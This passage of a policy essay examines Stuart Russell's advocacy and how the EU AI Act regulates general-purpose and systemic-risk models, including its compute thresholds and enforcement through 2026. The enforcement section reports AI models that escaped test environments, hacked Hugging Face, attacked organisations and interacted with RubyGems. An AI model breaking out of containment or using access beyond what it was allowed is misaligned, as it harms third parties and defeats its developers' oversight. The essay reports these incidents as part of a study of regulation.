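Russell signed two open letters against self-regulation around the end of November. One was addressed to the German government, and the other, published a few days earlier, was for a wider audience. In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, Marcus lists Bengio, Hinton, Russell, the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake and himself among the signatories. The Innovator also quotes both letters but names only Marcus, Hinton and Bengio, so the evidence for Russell's signature is Marcus's account. There is little reason to doubt it, since Marcus also signed and was writing at the time. The letter supporting Spain's proposal, reported on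 29 November in *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), is probably the one for a wider audience. The AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) was a separate letter to the French, Italian and German leaders.

The letter to the German government repeated the case for checking at the source, this time to argue that a voluntary agreement would not be enough. It said that only providers know a model's training data, safeguards and likely vulnerabilities, so if they do not deal with severe risks, nobody will. It added that even if most companies kept to such an agreement, one unsafe model could endanger the public.

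The claim that only the developer can deal with these risks is too strong for a hiring tool, because the Lyon firm could test its rankings for bias and refuse to sell a tool that failed. The claim is much more convincing when someone asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen. There may be no downstream company in that case, and a list of high-risk uses would not help, because nobody markets a chatbot for making pathogens. The argument for regulating the developer then doesn't depend on what is fair to small European firms.

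The wider letter called a foundation model a "single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications". It said that companies building on one could not repair its underlying flaws and, without rules for the developer, would become "liability magnets". It also argued that the rules would affect few companies, because training the most capable models was so expensive. There would be fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world, each capitalised at more than $100 million, compared with thousands of potential deployers in the EU.

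The signatories were willing to compromise substantially. Parliament's duties applied to every foundation model, and Russell had told the Senate that all AI systems should meet basic safety requirements, but he now supported a scheme that placed the main burden on perhaps 20 companies. Marcus thought this was the obvious compromise because some critics had objected that the earlier drafts asked too much of smaller companies. Bengio had told Marcus by email that the criterion for the upper tier was imperfect and should change over time, but that having some criterion was far better than leaving foundation models out.

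The letter's figures reflect who could afford to train such a model in 2023, which is only a rough guide to danger. If training became cheaper, a small company might build a model as capable as those of the original 20. Stanford CRFM proposed to define the upper tier by a model's effect on society, using measures such as the number of customers or high-risk products that depended on it. This would meet Bitkom's objection to using size, and it would help identify models whose flaws could spread through hundreds of hiring tools. It fits Russell's argument less well, because he wanted proof of safety before the public began to use a model. A new model has no customers on the day of its release, so an impact threshold would trigger the heavier checks only after public use had begun.

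### The deal of 8 December

The Commission had meanwhile offered a two-tier compromise, with a code of conduct for models that posed a systemic risk. Parliament would accept codes only in addition to binding transparency requirements for all foundation models. According to Open Future, Parliament's negotiators wanted a different two-tier system, with basic transparency requirements for every general-purpose model and binding duties on testing, cybersecurity and documentation for those that posed systemic risks. Digital Watch thought the talks were unlikely to finish on 6 December, the date set for the last trilogue.

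The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a "marathon session" (Hacker, 2023). They kept binding rules for all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for models with systemic risk. This was close to what the wider letter had asked for, but Parliament and the Spanish presidency had favoured a tiered approach before either letter appeared. The letters may have helped them hold out against the three governments, though nothing in the public record shows this. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar who had proposed his own layered rules for foundation models, welcomed the deal as a sign that the EU could still regulate technology, but criticised how it defined AI and treated foundation models and open-source developers.

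## What the Act requires, set against what Russell asked for

The deal of December 2023 became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission. Its rules on general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. They cover the model itself, so a provider can no longer stay outside the law by leaving a model's purpose unstated. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can generate language, images or video. Training GPT-3 took roughly three times as many operations.

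### Duties for every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, lists four main duties. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and how it performed. On request, they must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. They must tell companies that plan to build on the model enough about its capabilities and limitations for those companies to comply with the Act. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content.

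The duty to inform other companies still protects trade secrets. Lilian Edwards thought this qualification could make the French version of the duty meaningless. The final text is firmer because it sets a minimum. According to the Commission, a provider must describe the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, and the type and origin of its training data. The minimum does not include the results of bias tests, though a bias the provider knows about is arguably a limitation it has to explain.

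In the hiring example, the American company must now give the Lyon firm this information, even if its documentation never mentions hiring. The Lyon firm is still the provider of a high-risk system and must assess its own tool.

A company that trains someone else's model further becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes.

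Developers of free, open-source models need not prepare either set of documentation if they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Mozilla proposed a similar exemption in 2022, but only for developers who documented their models well enough for others to comply. The Act has no such condition, so a small firm may learn less about how an open model was tested than about how a closed one was.

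### Heavier duties and the code of practice

Some models also carry what the Act calls systemic risk, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact" capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add models below that figure.

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In that notice, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk after all, and the Commission accepts or rejects the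 argument.

The code of practice of July 2025 has three chapters on how to meet these duties, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused that summer, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the law and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code in place of binding rules. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported in February that the EU had set up a taskforce of signatories to put the code into practice.

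A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Russell's requests and the final law

The table draws on what Russell told different audiences, since he never gave the EU a single list of demands. The three requests from his Senate testimony were advice to American lawmakers. "Own" marks requests he made alone, and "co-signed" marks those he made with others. FLI made one request without him.

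| Request | Source | What the Act does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the model's maker | Own: 2022 hearing, where he asked for checks on accuracy and fairness at the source | All makers must document their models, with some open-source exemptions; only makers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks | Partly met |
| Information for downstream companies | FLI's 2022 draft articles, without Russell's signature | Makers must supply it, subject to trade secrets and the open-source exemption | Met |
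| Binding law instead of self-regulation | Co-signed: November 2023 letters | The duties are binding and the code is one way to meet them | Met |
| Heavier duties for the most capable models | Co-signed: November 2023 letter backing Spain's proposal | Systemic-risk models carry added duties | Met |
| Proof of safety before release | Own: 2023 Senate testimony | Makers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, but need not prove them safe | Not met |
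| Licensing | Own: 2023 Senate testimony | Makers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, but need no permission | Not met |
| Withdrawal for unacceptable behaviour | Own: 2023 Senate testimony | The Commission can order withdrawal, but no behaviour triggers it automatically | Partly met |
| The right to know one is talking to a machine | Own: 2023 World Economic Forum interview | Chatbots must make this clear unless it is obvious | Met |

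The first verdict could be more generous, because the 2021 draft put almost no duties on makers of general-purpose models. But the Act still falls short of what Russell specifically asked for. Article 53 requires the provider of an ordinary model to record the results of its evaluations, but sets no standard for how accurate or fair the model has to be. GPT-3, whose bias against Muslims was FLI's main example, took about a thirtieth of the computing power that triggers the heavier duties, so its maker today would have to document the model but not correct it.

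It is also debatable whether the Act requires the proof of safety Russell asked for. The European Commission describes the Act as requiring companies to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before releasing them in the EU. Russell wanted models that fail to be kept off the market, but Article 55 doesn't set a standard that models must pass. Providers judge their own results, and no regulator has to approve the release. If the Commission thinks a model is too dangerous, it has to show that it is, whereas Russell would require the provider to show beforehand that the model is safe enough to release.

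The last row owes little to Russell, since the right to know was already in the Commission's 2021 draft.

### The compute threshold

The 10²⁵ threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Bitkom had complained in 2023 that size does not indicate risk, and the problem grows with time. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take 2 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so an equally dangerous successor would fall well below the threshold. As companies spend more on computing, models that are no longer remarkable will cross it. The threshold also does not count computation used after training, when a model works through a hard problem before answering.

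The best argument for the compute threshold is that a developer knows the figure before anyone uses the model, which isn't true of Stanford CRFM's proposed measures of impact. Good tests of dangerous abilities would be better than either, but in 2023 researchers disagreed about how to run them. A compute threshold also spares small firms. The European Commission says training a model above the threshold costs tens of millions and only a handful of companies currently do it, which is close to what the November 2023 letter promised.

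The Act partly allows for the threshold's faults. A provider can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a smaller model, taking account of how many businesses and people use it. Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review". The threshold is therefore a tolerable first filter, provided the Commission does look for dangerous models below it.

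### Enforcement up to December 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could do little more than cooperate with providers. If a company had signed the code but not yet carried it out in full, the Office would assume it was acting in good faith. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has few people for the work. Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's 140 staff.

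The first serious case came from accidents in testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation.

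No formal proceedings had begun by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Russell had proposed to the Senate that certain behaviours, including breaking into other computers, should force a system off the market at once.

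Whether the Act covers these accidents at all is in dispute. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, says the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for such research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation". He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that experts disagree on how the AI Office can use its powers while a developer is still testing a model.

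The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading has a practical basis, because a company can hardly reduce a model's risks before release if its duties begin only on the day of release. The reading is harder to defend for a model that the company never releases. The regulation's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the regulation defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these models to escape. The answer may depend largely on whether the companies had already put the same models on the market in some form.

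The Commission has a firmer complaint about reporting. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. Stronger remedies may also have limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider facing a market restriction can say it has shut down the model and is using another.

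The EU has moved to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reports that Parliament voted to postpone them to 2 December 2027, with a later date for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that talks with the Council then broke down over machinery and medical devices. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was nevertheless part of the Act by late July 2026. On Parliament's date, the Lyon firm would have no high-risk duties until December 2027, while the American company already has to document its model. Under the 2021 draft, the Lyon firm would have had high-risk duties and the American company would not have had to document its model.

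### What Russell has said since

Russell's public statements in 2026 have mostly concerned AI that matches or exceeds human ability, the other sense of "general-purpose AI". In a January interview, Handelsblatt's *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“* (2026), he said companies developing such systems should have to prove that they are safe and benefit people. He admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft. In February he explained why he did not expect companies to restrain themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he believed that the heads of the main AI companies wanted to "disarm", but that any who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and be ousted by their investors.

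Russell returned to the European Parliament in late February. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes the meeting in *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, also spoke there. Russell said "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that this might go down as the greatest moral failure of any government. He told members that most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. PauseAI gives no source for that figure.

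PauseAI does not quote Russell on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, his subject at the 2022 hearing. Fournes, not Russell, said that the Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from superintelligence. The Commission now counts loss of control among the systemic risks that providers must assess, though Fournes's description may fit the 2021 draft.

Russell called for licensing again in a Guardian column on 17 June. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), he wants a licensing regime with minimum safety standards that companies must meet before they build and release the most advanced, or "frontier", systems. He tied the argument to recent alarm over Anthropic's latest model and warned against waiting for a catastrophe.

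The word "build" matters because a licence needed before training would cover a model that escapes during testing, and lawyers would have no research exemption to argue about. But a regulator needs a standard to license against, and Russell had conceded in January that nobody can easily say what the standard for safety should be. He would accept that companies may have to wait as a result. A government less worried about extinction than he is, or more worried about falling behind other countries, might not accept that delay.

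### How much influence Russell had

The timing is some evidence that Russell changed the law. The French proposal came two months after his testimony to Parliament, and the December 2023 deal came about two weeks after the open letters.

Neither coincidence is strong evidence of Russell's influence. France made its proposal in the Council, which he had not addressed, and Parliament and Spain favoured a tiered approach before he signed the letters. FLI presented the French text as its own success, but it had campaigned for the change and so had reason to take credit.

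ChatGPT probably mattered more to the final text than any single advocate. The Council's text was largely complete when ChatGPT was released, while Parliament settled its position afterwards and went much further. But the French proposal came six months before the release, so at least one large government had already accepted the case for covering general-purpose AI, and Russell was among the people making that case.

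The most successful requests in the table also had many other supporters. Licensing and proof of safety, which Russell called for in his own name, did not become law. This suggests that he had more influence as part of a coalition than alone, but the evidence is weak because he made those demands to American senators a month after the European Parliament had settled its position. An official involved in the French proposal or the December talks could resolve the question by saying what changed their mind, but none has publicly credited Russell.
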